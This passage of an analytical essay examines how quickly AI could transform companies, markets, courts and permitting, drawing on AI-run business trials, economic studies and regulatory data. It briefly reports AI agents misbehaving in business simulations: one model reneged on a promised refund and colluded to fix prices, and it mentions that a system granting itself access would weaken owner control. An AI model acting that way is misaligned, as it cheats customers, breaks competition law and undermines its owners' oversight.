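Steve fixed the problem by changing its *harness*, the software that gives agents their tasks, tools and rules. When agents disagree about who should do something, a coordinating agent now decides. Companies do roughly the same when they put two quarrelling departments under one manager.

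The repair stops the loop, but a job will still fail if the coordinator gives it to an agent without access. Checking access before assigning the work would be better, because it would prevent the dispute. Letting the system grant itself whatever access it lacks would be quicker still, but it would weaken the owner's control, and Skyfall says changes to the harness must stay within the owner's limits.

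Seymour Cash shows that a supervising agent isn't necessarily a good supervisor. Steve's coordinator has an easier job because it is easy to tell whether the website was updated. A loop is also easy to detect, since the same task keeps reappearing. The onion contract was more dangerous because both agents agreed, so there was no dispute to alert anyone.

The episode also gives Patel's argument modest support. If the same harness runs all three businesses, Skyfall can give them all the new rule at once. Three human-run companies would each have to learn it separately, and might lose it when a manager left.

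### Simulated businesses

Simulations allow fairer comparisons, because every manager can start with the same business. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, from February 2025, an AI starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the only human tester finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a harder version that simulates a whole year, up from about $5,000 for its predecessor. Andon estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

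Higher profits came with worse conduct. Andon reported that Opus 4.6 promised a refund and then chose not to pay it, and that it arranged to fix prices when competing with other AI-run machines. Claudius lost money partly because it was too eager to please customers, so developers have a reason to train tougher business agents. A tougher agent that also breaks the law would need closer supervision, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

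Researchers at Skyfall designed a more demanding game, *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025). The player builds rides and shops, hires staff and tries to make a park as valuable as possible. The player takes one action each morning, and simulated guests then spend the day in the park. The easy version lasts 50 days. The medium version lasts 100 days and adds research, which the player must pay for before building better attractions.

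OpenAI's GPT-5 did best among the AI models, with 8.8% of the human score in the easy version and 4.4% in the medium one. After 100 days of practice, it reached 6.5% in the medium version, where the human score was still about 15 times as high. The comparison is deliberately harsh, because the human players could try the same park repeatedly and share strategies. It measures how far the models were from expert play, and a person who had only read the manual might also have done badly.

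The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Models other than GPT-5 researched an expensive roller coaster in 14 games but didn't build it in 13 of them. Some models spent over 40% of their turns waiting. A simple placement rule, such as putting rides near water, worked better than the models' own choices. These are planning failures, whereas Claudius could easily have made money on the soft drink without planning.

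Steve uses a simulation of each business to compare possible actions, so its planning depends on how well that simulation matches real customers. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-5 Nano, a perfect simulation that let it look four days ahead, its score more than tripled. When it used an AI-generated simulation instead, its score in the easy version fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Skyfall's revenue figures can't show how accurate Steve's simulation is, but a record of its forecasts and what then happened could.

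All the models in the amusement park test date from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The results are a reason to test newer models on long plans, but they aren't evidence that those models would fail.

### Who signs, and who is liable

An AI system isn't a legal person in the United States or Europe, so it can't own a shop or be sued for what the shop does. A company is a legal person, and an AI-run company is normally an ordinary company whose owners let AI make decisions. People sign the documents for which the law or a cautious landlord requires a human signature. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. These formalities don't take long if the owner is willing, so they do little to slow AI-run companies that people own.

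The AI's decisions can still bind the company. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which software can make a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If Luna had dismissed someone illegally, the worker could have brought a claim against Andon Labs.

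It would be harder to hold anyone liable if the company had no people behind it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might already allow such a company. A person would set up a limited liability company, which doesn't need a board of directors, and adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides. The person would then leave, and the company would continue without members. Other lawyers disagree that this is legal, and some states dissolve a company that stays without members for too long. This would be harder to do with an ordinary corporation, since Delaware requires every director to be a human being and Britain requires at least one human director.

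Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such a company would be hard to deter. Nobody could send it to prison, and states that compete for company registrations would have little reason to forbid it. Victims could still claim its assets, but if it had $10,000 and caused $1 million of damage, they would recover at most 1% of their losses. Limited liability protects human shareholders in much the same way, but a human manager who commits fraud can personally face a lawsuit or prison.

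Legislators have mostly moved to rule out rights for AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Since 2021, by contrast, Wyoming has allowed a type of company that can leave part of its management to software, though such a company still has members.

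A ban on AI managers might change less than it appears to, because Skyfall or Andon Labs could name a person as manager and have that person approve whatever the AI recommends. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and the manager spends an eight-hour day reviewing them, each decision gets about 29 seconds. The manager could be held liable but would know little about most of the decisions.

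## Whether new companies can replace slow ones

Banking can change even if a slow bank doesn't, because the bank's customers can leave for a rival that already uses AI. Nobody then has to persuade the slow bank's managers or redesign its departments. The rival could be a company run by AI or an ordinary one that built its work around AI from the start.

New companies have transformed whole industries by replacing older ones, but this has usually taken decades. AI seems to be helping people start small companies, but there is much less evidence that those companies have taken many customers from older ones.

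### Counting companies or counting sales

In February, Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, responded to a widely shared scenario in which AI rapidly displaces office workers. It accepted that AI might speed up its own improvement, but argued that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". It expected adoption to follow the usual S-curve, partly because changing an organization is expensive. The firm also cited survey data showing that the share of adults using generative AI every day at work had stayed fairly stable.

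In *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a reply on his blog, Offsetting Behaviour, the economist Eric Crampton agreed that old institutions are slow, but asked what would happen if new companies overtook them. If companies that use AI well become much more productive, slower ones might go out of business. Crampton therefore suggested weighting AI use by market share. He was tentative, but saw potential for tiny firms to quickly take a lot of business from others.

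To see why the weighting matters, suppose that 10% of the companies in an industry use AI fully and need a fifth as many workers per dollar of sales as the others.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies that use AI fully | 10% | 10% |
| Their share of sales | 10% | 50% |
| Their share of workers | 2% | 17% |

Even if AI companies had taken half the industry's sales, a survey of companies would show no change, and five in six workers would still work for the slower companies. To grow from a tenth of sales to half, the AI companies would have to raise the ratio of their sales to everyone else's ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. That takes 12 years if the ratio grows by 20% a year, and a little over five if it grows by 50%.

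A high weighted share wouldn't prove Crampton right, though. He is right only if the share rises because companies that use AI are winning customers, but it would also rise if big companies, which already use AI more than small ones, bought more AI.

The main advantage of faster rivals is that they don't have to change an existing organization. They still face some of the limits on Citadel Securities' list. They need electricity and computing power, and if automation spreads quickly, computing could become so expensive that people are cheaper for some tasks.

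### Shops and steel mills

American retail in the 1990s is the best-known example of productivity rising because new businesses replaced old ones. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all the growth in sales workers' productivity came from more productive shops opening and much less productive ones closing.

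But many of the new shops belonged to large national chains, and many of those that closed were independent. The study counts a new branch as an entrant even if its owner has been in business for decades. A chain could work out its methods once and repeat them in every new shop, much as Patel expects AI companies to copy themselves. So retail is good evidence that opening new sites can spread better methods, but weaker evidence that new companies spread them. Entry and exit later declined in retail, which seems to have been one of the first American sectors where this happened, according to Artz et al. in *Churning in Rural and Urban Retail Markets*.

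Steel is a cleaner test because an existing mill couldn't switch to the new technology. Traditional mills made steel from iron ore and coal, while *minimills*, which were much smaller, melted scrap in electric furnaces. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) followed American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. Minimills made 24% of hot-rolled bar, a fairly simple product, in 1977 and 81% in 2002. On the logistic curve, that is an r of about 0.10, or 42 years to go from 10% to 90%. The median technology in the data of Greene, Gidden and colleagues spread faster, with an r of 0.16.

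Minimills were slower still to enter the market for sheet steel, which must be higher quality. They made only about 15% of hot-rolled sheet in 1997. AI companies might likewise take over routine bookkeeping long before they handle a multinational's tax disputes.

Minimills spread slowly partly because their advantage was modest. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that minimills produced about 7.5% more than traditional mills from the same inputs. An AI company with half its rivals' costs could cut prices much further and probably grow much faster. The pace also depended on the state of the market. Plants that opened between 1982 and 1992, when the industry was shrinking severely, gained a 20% market share, compared with 5% for those that opened in the previous two decades.

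Less productive companies can survive beside better ones for a long time. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

Sunk costs help explain this. Suppose an old mill spends $90 to make a tonne of steel and has already paid for its buildings. A new mill could make a tonne for $75, but would also need $20 per tonne to pay for construction, for a total of $95. At a price of $92, the old mill stays open and nobody builds the new one. Factory owners who kept their steam-era buildings faced a similar calculation. An AI company that does office work has little to build, so sunk costs protect its established rivals less.

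### How quickly companies come and go

New workplaces employ a small share of workers at first. In the last quarter of 2025, 338,000 private workplaces opened in the United States with about a million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). That is about 0.76% of private employment, or about 3% a year at that rate. Of the workplaces that opened in the year to March 2013, only 50.6% were still operating after five years and 34.7% after ten, the bureau's figures show.

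These numbers allow a rough estimate of how fast new companies ordinarily replace old ones. If 3% of jobs are at new workplaces each year, and those jobs disappear at the same rate as the workplaces close, then after ten years about a sixth of all jobs will be at workplaces less than ten years old. AI would have to triple the 3% rate to raise that share to half. The estimate is rough because successful newcomers grow, and some new workplaces are branches of old companies. An AI company could also take many customers while creating very few jobs.

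Companies can also constantly open and close without small ones gaining a larger share of jobs. Small businesses have accounted for about 71% of the jobs that American companies created and cut since 1993, but their share of private employment has stayed slightly below half, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026). A new restaurant, for example, often replaces another restaurant.

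### Companies that started with AI

Americans filed 5.6 million applications to start businesses in 2025, and applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT's release, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*. Applications from one-person businesses have risen more than 20% since early 2025, and the Nasdaq Economic Institute links this to AI, according to Axios's *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026).

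Few business applications lead to a company that could threaten an incumbent. The Census Bureau expected applications from May 2024 to produce 27,898 businesses with employees within a year, fewer than one for every ten of the more than 400,000 applications people file in a typical month. The increase in applications also began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

The most detailed attempt to isolate AI's effect is *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which used over 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. It divided China into areas of about 5 square kilometres and compared those where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the areas with AI patents gained about five extra companies each per quarter, which adds up to 6.0% of all new companies in China. Small companies accounted for the whole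 increase, and fewer large ones started.

The comparison rules out explanations that apply to a whole city, and places with many patents unrelated to AI had no similar rise. But China ended its strict Covid controls in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and districts with many technology workers may have recovered differently from their neighbours. OpenAI also didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so founders had to get around the restriction or wait for Chinese models. The 6.0% figure is therefore less certain than one might expect from such a large dataset.

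AI also seems to be making start-ups smaller. A study of nearly 95,000 American start-ups, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, found that those whose work was most exposed to AI cut employment by about 8% after ChatGPT's release. The number of active start-ups in exposed industries rose by about 7%, so start-ups in those industries employ about as many people in total as before (0.92 × 1.07 ≈ 0.98).

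In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) found that start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer employees than others of the same age and industry, but similar valuations. Each employee may produce more, but a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and investors may be too optimistic about AI. In Emergence Capital's *Beyond Benchmarks 2026*, non-AI companies had more revenue per employee than AI companies in every segment. Emergence invests in start-ups, so it had little reason to want this result. AI companies may have less revenue per employee only because they are younger and hiring ahead of their sales, but so far their efficiency is clearer in their valuations than in their revenue.

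The best causal evidence comes from a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, showed some of them how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The largest gains went to the top tenth of start-ups, so a typical one probably gained much less than the average.

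This result supports both sides of the argument. Start-ups that use AI well can grow faster, and those in the experiment sought 39.5% less outside capital, which lowers one barrier to entry. But even companies with no old departments didn't know where to use AI until somebody showed them. An established company could learn from the same examples, although it would have more to reorganize.

Nobody yet knows how well these companies survive. One founded just after ChatGPT's release won't be five years old until late 2027. These studies also don't measure how much of older companies' sales start-ups have taken, which is what Crampton's argument depends on.

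Homework help is one market where AI has clearly taken an incumbent's customers. Chegg, an American company that sold students step-by-step answers, told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. In October 2025 it announced it would cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Students could switch in a minute and had little to lose if the new service disappointed them, which is true of few bank or hospital customers.

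### What protects established companies

The consultancy BCG asks insurance executives to imagine a rival with no employees that charges half as much and settles claims in minutes. In this scenario, the older insurer's share price collapses within hours. Its customers would probably take much longer to leave.

In the United States, a new insurer would need a licence in each state where it wanted to sell, and enough capital to pay claims after a disaster. It would also have to convince people that it would pay. BCG thinks customers might doubt this, and suggests that an established insurer could guarantee the new company's policies in return for a share of the profit. A very low price might make people more suspicious. AI could help with the licence application and the advertising, but it couldn't give a new company a long record of paying claims.

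Contracts delay customers who already want to switch. If a software company's customers are on three-year contracts, and a third of those contracts expire each year, only a third of the customers can leave in any one year. A rival that wins 30% of the customers who are free to leave each year would have 10% of the company's customers after one year and 30% after three. Customers may also have to move years of records to the new system. AI agents could make that much easier, which would weaken one of the incumbents' better defences.

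Rules that incumbents like give them some protection from new companies. Many American states require anyone building certain medical facilities to show that the area needs them, and existing hospitals can object. In most states only lawyers may own a law firm, so an AI company can sell software to law firms but can't simply buy one. Physical networks are an even harder obstacle, since few cities would want a second set of electricity cables under every street.

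Industries therefore differ greatly in how open they are to replacement. This is a rough ranking.

| Openness | Examples | Main obstacles for a new company |
|---|---|---|
| High | Homework help, digital marketing, simple software | Competition from other newcomers |
| Medium | Accounting, legal work, business software | Trust, contracts, ownership rules |
| Low | Banking, insurance, hospitals, carmaking | Licences, capital, a record of results |
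| Almost none | Electricity grids, courts, tax offices | Competition is impractical or illegal |

The evidence from China fits this order. Cai and colleagues found the largest increases in new companies in industries such as retail, business services and online platforms, and slight decreases in construction and manufacturing. But newcomers in open industries can also be replaced. Of the American workplaces that opened in the year to March 2013, 29.1% of those in the information industry lasted ten years, compared with 43.6% in manufacturing.

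Crampton's own example illustrates the bottom row. He was impressed that Aella, a writer who runs her own surveys, had used Claude to make better data graphics than New Zealand's national statistics office. But the office can legally require people and companies to answer its questions, and a start-up can't take that power from it by making better charts. An AI company can compete only for the parts of an institution's work that anyone is allowed to do.

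### Incumbents that feel threatened

A rival can alarm an established company without winning most of the market. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, fixed costs of $50 million and other costs of $40 million that rise and fall with sales. It makes a profit of $10 million. If it loses a sixth of its sales, the profit disappears, because the fixed costs stay the same. Its managers may therefore start to take AI seriously while the newcomer is still small, so the newcomer could speed up adoption without replacing any company.

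The steel industry gives reason to doubt that competition from new companies will make old ones much better. Traditional steelmakers had caught up with minimills in average productivity by 2002, but Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that this happened because the weakest traditional mills closed and the better ones took over their output. The surviving mills hadn't improved much. Insurers may find it easier to adapt because they can buy the same AI as their rivals, whereas steelmakers couldn't convert a traditional mill to minimill technology.

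Buying AI in a hurry can also make an older company less productive for a while. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before the current kind of AI was common. Productivity fell at first in plants that used AI, and older plants had most of the losses. About half of the older plants' losses came from giving up management practices that had worked well. Companies that got through this period later grew faster on average. But a company that has just lost a sixth of its sales may not be able to afford a bad year, so it could adopt AI sooner out of fear of a rival and still be too weak to finish reorganizing.

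Threatened companies can also respond without adopting AI, by cutting prices, buying the newcomer or lobbying for rules that keep it out. Lobbying would be most tempting in industries that already require licences. Regulators there already ask whether newcomers are safe, so incumbents can easily present a wish for less competition as concern for customers, and sometimes that concern would be justified.

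Another option, suggested by BCG, is for an established company to set up a separate AI-based business and move work into it as it grows. The parent company can provide its brand and capital, and perhaps help the new business get a licence, while leaving the old departments alone until customers have moved. In banking and insurance, this could be faster than reorganizing the old company or waiting for an outsider to replace it. Retail chains did something similar when they spread their methods by opening new shops. But managers have to fund a business that will take customers from their own departments, and many will want to put that off as long as the old business is profitable.

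## Whether AI can speed up government, law and permits

Regulators, courts, legislatures and licensing bodies have no real competitors, so their delays last until somebody changes how they work. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor can't take its application to a faster regulator, the way a customer can leave a slow bank. AI could speed up this work by drafting and checking applications and finding outdated rules. It can also help people file more objections and lawsuits, which slow the same institutions down.

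AI has clearly sped up some of the paperwork, but there is much less evidence that it has sped up whole approvals. American federal courts now receive far more cases from people without lawyers, probably in part because of AI.

### From application to appeal

| Stage | Paperwork AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | Draft documents, find missing information | Site surveys, engineering tests, clinical trials |
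| Reviewing it | Check calculations, compare earlier cases | New tests that reviewers ask for, decisions by accountable staff |
| Consultation | Sort and summarize comments | The period in which people may comment |
| Decision | Draft the reasons | Meetings, votes, notice periods |
| Appeal | Draft arguments, search past rulings | Hearings, judges' time |

Some of the waiting in the last column protects people's rights. Residents need time to hear about a proposal and decide what they think of it, and shortening the wait would leave them less time to do this.

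A recent change to American nuclear rules shows how much of the total time such waiting can take. On 2 April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, proposed letting applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. It received 136 comments and finalized the rule in late October, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule was to take effect 30 days after publication, a wait that federal law generally requires. The whole process took about eight months. An AI could read 136 comments in minutes, but if people had a month or two to write them, the process would still take at least two or three months, including the 30-day wait.

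### Did AI speed up nuclear licensing?

The most impressive measured saving is in preparing applications. An AI tool called Gordian turned an existing safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC application in one day, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A team typically needs four to six weeks. The tool also listed missing information.

But Gordian was reorganizing an analysis engineers had already done, and people still had to check the result. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, from the American Nuclear Society, reports that the tool had some trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. Confusing a pipe's normal operating pressure with the pressure it must never exceed would be a serious error in a reactor application.

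Reviews have become faster too. The NRC lists these planned and actual times for civilian projects.

| Project | Planned months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 |

AI can't explain all of this. The two Hermes reactors and the Abilene reactor had their permits by the end of 2024, before the NRC delivered its first internal AI tool in 2025. Hermes 2 closely resembled Hermes 1, so reviewers could reuse their earlier work. Political pressure also grew. A 2024 law told the agency to license reactors more efficiently, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months.

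In November 2026 the NRC issued a permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas. Staff had finished the safety review a month early. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that a spokeswoman attributed this to a core team of experts and close work with the applicant. She didn't mention AI. Dow hasn't committed to building the plant, which would also need a separate licence to operate.

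Another NRC official, Basia Sall, does credit AI with shortening reviews in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). Sall may be right, but AI was introduced at the same time as the new deadlines, so separating their effects would require comparing similar applications reviewed with and without AI. Larger figures are estimates of what AI could do. The Department of Energy cites a study estimating that AI could cut drafting and review times by up to 50%. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) estimates that AI could cut review time by 65%, but adds that adopting the proposed process would take political will.

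### Environmental reviews and the fear of lawsuits

American agencies also have to study the environmental effects of projects they approve. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91% of energy-related federal actions qualified for an exclusion from detailed review. Full environmental impact statements are slower, taking about four years on average. In June 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a two-year deadline for its own statements, but Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, points out that setting a limit does not show that reviews have become faster.

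The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Streamlining Permitting and Identifying Undue Burdens on American Energy* promotes PermitAI, a tool from one of its laboratories, as a way to speed up environmental reviews. Measuring its effect will be hard because the law is changing at the same time, and letting officials skip most of a study saves far more time than having them write it with AI. *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026) reports that several recent laws and a Supreme Court ruling have narrowed what reviews must cover. The White House says agencies have adopted 195 new exclusions and that the Interior Department's emergency procedures can clear some energy and mining projects in under 28 days, according to 100 Percent Fed Up's *President Trump's Permitting Overhaul Just Hit A Major New Milestone* (2026), a partisan summary.

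*The Costs of Federal Permitting* (2026), by the law professor Nicholas Bagley, gives a reason to doubt that faster writing will help much. It concludes that most of the cost comes from agencies and developers protecting themselves against lawsuits. An agency can always study one more alternative or consult one more expert, and it can't know in advance which omission a judge will object to, so a 1,000-page study is partly protection against a lawsuit.

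AI makes it easier to produce the extra analysis that helps agencies defend their decisions in court, but agencies may respond by producing more of it. If an AI can analyse 20 alternative routes for a power line overnight, a cautious lawyer may want all 20 in the study. Opponents can use AI to search those extra pages for mistakes. Bagley expects deadlines to achieve little for a similar reason, and thinks only reforms that change the incentives created by judicial review will make a large difference.

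### Drug reviews and public consultations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. During an earlier pilot, an FDA official said that AI had taken minutes to do review tasks that used to take three days. A few weeks after the launch, other employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. Neither account measures how long it takes to approve a drug.

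The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If a drug spends seven years in trials and one year under review, halving the review time shortens the total by about 6%. In 2025 the agency began promising decisions within one or two months for selected drugs, partly by having senior reviewers consider each application together. Faster approvals of those drugs would therefore be poor evidence that Elsa speeds up reviews.

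Britain has better evidence about a narrower task. Its government built an AI tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations into themes. In its first trial, on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult found nearly the same themes as officials did. The government later reported that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

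This is a real saving, but the government's figure of 75,000 working days a year is a projection. If a consultation stays open for 12 weeks and officials then need eight weeks to analyse the responses, instant analysis would cut the total from 20 weeks to 12. Ministers would still have to decide what to do. And if AI multiplies the number of comments, as people suspect it did in Southern California, officials may need such a tool just to keep up.

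### Writing and repealing rules

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that rules only needed to be "good enough". The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help write and update its laws, and predicted this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Both figures are targets, and neither measures how quickly a finished rule took effect.

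Drafting a rule quickly could even delay it, because American courts can strike down a rule that the agency hasn't explained properly, and the agency may then have to start again. The Emirates have fewer such obstacles, since the rulers face no elected opposition that could block a law. That probably speeds up lawmaking there more than any drafting tool does.

Finding rules to repeal is a more promising use. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes an AI tool that searched 500 million words of state law for things like compulsory reports and fees. An earlier project with San Francisco's city attorney led to legislation that streamlined over a third of the city's reporting requirements. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered agencies to remove outdated requirements, based partly on the tool's results.

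AI did the reading, which might have taken people years, while elected officials still decided what to repeal. But reading was not always the obstacle. New York still has a rule about reporting on "subversive" teachers, part of a measure that the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967. Lawyers surely knew about the ruling, but nobody removed the text. Repeals may also save less time than one would expect from their number, because about 30% of California's ongoing reports may never have been written. The best candidates for repeal are requirements for reports like one that took 3,500 staff hours and cost over $870,000.

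### Governments that chose to go faster

Governments can also speed up adoption by removing purchasing steps. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for $1 each for a year, and soon made similar deals with Anthropic and Google. Agencies no longer had to negotiate separately or find much money. The AI Futures Project reports that the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies that summer. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

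Governments can remove legal steps by granting exemptions. In January 2026 Utah let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for many common drugs without a doctor's approval, though doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Utah could do this quickly because it had already set up an office that can waive state rules for AI trials.

Overriding state laws has proved harder. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can sign such an order quickly, but it can't repeal a state law. For that, the department has to win in court or Congress has to act.

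People made all these choices, and their reasons can be explained without assuming that AI is good at lobbying. AI companies wanted customers and fewer state rules, and a $1 introductory price is an old sales technique. Officials also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. AI may have helped write some of the documents, but a competent lawyer could have written them too.

AI's value did influence policy. Trump's order on nuclear licensing named AI as one of the industries that need more power. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects that AI companies could use superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. None of these cases tests that prediction.

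### More lawsuits without lawyers

From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, an increase of 55%.

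The total number of cases filed rose by only 2.9%, but each court now has more to deal with. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of cases without lawyers. By mid-2025, the number of these entries per court was 158% higher than before capable AI, and the cases weren't ending any sooner. The Decoder notes that cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries each.

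It's harder to say how much of this AI caused. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before ChatGPT's release and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors can be unreliable, especially on legal text. It also cites, as other possible causes, rising household debt and 2025 cuts at the federal agencies that used to bring cases on people's behalf.

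Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners, who have little access to chatbots, as a comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for earlier trends. The comparison rules out causes that affect both groups equally, but not credit card debt or weaker consumer protection, which matter much more to people outside prison. AI is probably an important cause, but these studies don't show exactly how much of the rise it explains.

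Some of the people filing these extra lawsuits have good claims and could never afford a lawyer. But so far, AI seems to help them start cases more than win them. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of similar ones that didn't, and found no difference in how often the plaintiffs won.

The same thing may be happening in state courts, which handle nearly all American cases. Over a third of the civil lawsuits filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI writing, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

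Some reports may overstate AI's role in backlogs. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) quotes a judge who expects twice the usual 3,500 cases and blames immigration arrests and AI. Detained immigrants were filing about 100 petitions a week, or 5,200 a year at that rate, which is more than the whole increase. AI's effect was clearer for the court's magistrate judges, who handle many motions from people without lawyers. The judge said that people using AI submitted longer filings and often objected to routine rulings that nobody used to contest.

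A small increase in filings can create a backlog when a court is already near capacity. A court that can finish 100 cases a month and receives 98 keeps up. If filings rise by 5%, it receives about 103 a month and falls behind by roughly 35 cases a year. If AI also saves judges 5% of their time on each case, they can finish 105 a month and no backlog forms. Over 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). But courts have to decide what judges may safely delegate to AI, whereas people can start using chatbots to sue right away. Adding permanent federal judgeships also requires an act of Congress.

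### When a company benefits from delay

A company can also use AI to prolong a dispute while it keeps operating. Suppose it earns $2 million a month from a practice that a regulator wants to stop. A motion with a 5% chance of delaying the case by a month is worth $100,000. The company won't file the motion if lawyers charge $150,000 to prepare it, but it will if AI cuts the cost to $30,000, and it may file several.

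The rise in activity in cases with lawyers is consistent with this, but lawyers may just as well be using AI to argue more thoroughly. Judges can punish frivolous motions or order a company to stop the disputed practice until the case ends. Penalties that grow with each month of delay would remove much of the incentive to stall. Without such measures, AI could help more companies grow first and deal with legal challenges later, as Uber did.

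### Would cheap intelligence have modernized air traffic control?

Narayanan and Kapoor give American air traffic control as an example of an institution that didn't modernize. It is a useful test because everyone agrees that the old equipment is a problem. In 2025 some towers still used floppy disks and paper strips to track flights.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finished replacing its main computer system for high-altitude traffic in 2015, about four years late, largely because of software faults. Programmers with today's AI agents might have found many of those faults sooner and shortened the delay, but the FAA would still have had to test every repair without endangering aircraft.

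Other delays had little to do with a shortage of expertise. In 2010 the FAA required most aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that broadcasts their position, but gave owners until 2020 to install it. The government's 2025 modernization plan includes 25,000 new radios and new connections at more than 4,600 sites, which technicians have to install while planes keep flying. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July, but the administration said it needed billions more.

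Canada had access to much the same technology and expertise as the United States. In 1996 it handed air traffic control to a non-profit company that charges airlines fees and can borrow money for long projects. The company replaced paper strips with electronic ones years before most American towers did. Canada has less traffic, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that funding and control mattered more than a shortage of skilled people. A 2017 attempt to create a similar organization in the United States failed in Congress, where owners of private planes lobbied against it. AI could have helped both supporters and opponents of the reform write better arguments.

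Cheap AI would therefore probably have saved a few years on software and planning, but it would not have prevented most of the delay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutional reform is much less predictable because many people may have to agree to it.

### Approvals that nobody contests

AI shortens drafting, checking and sorting, does not change comment periods or votes, and can lengthen disputes. The net effect depends on how often people sue. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The appeals row shows the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by its length, which start at 20% and 18 months.

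| Months | Without AI | Faster paperwork | Chance of a lawsuit also rises to 60% | Lawsuits also take 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
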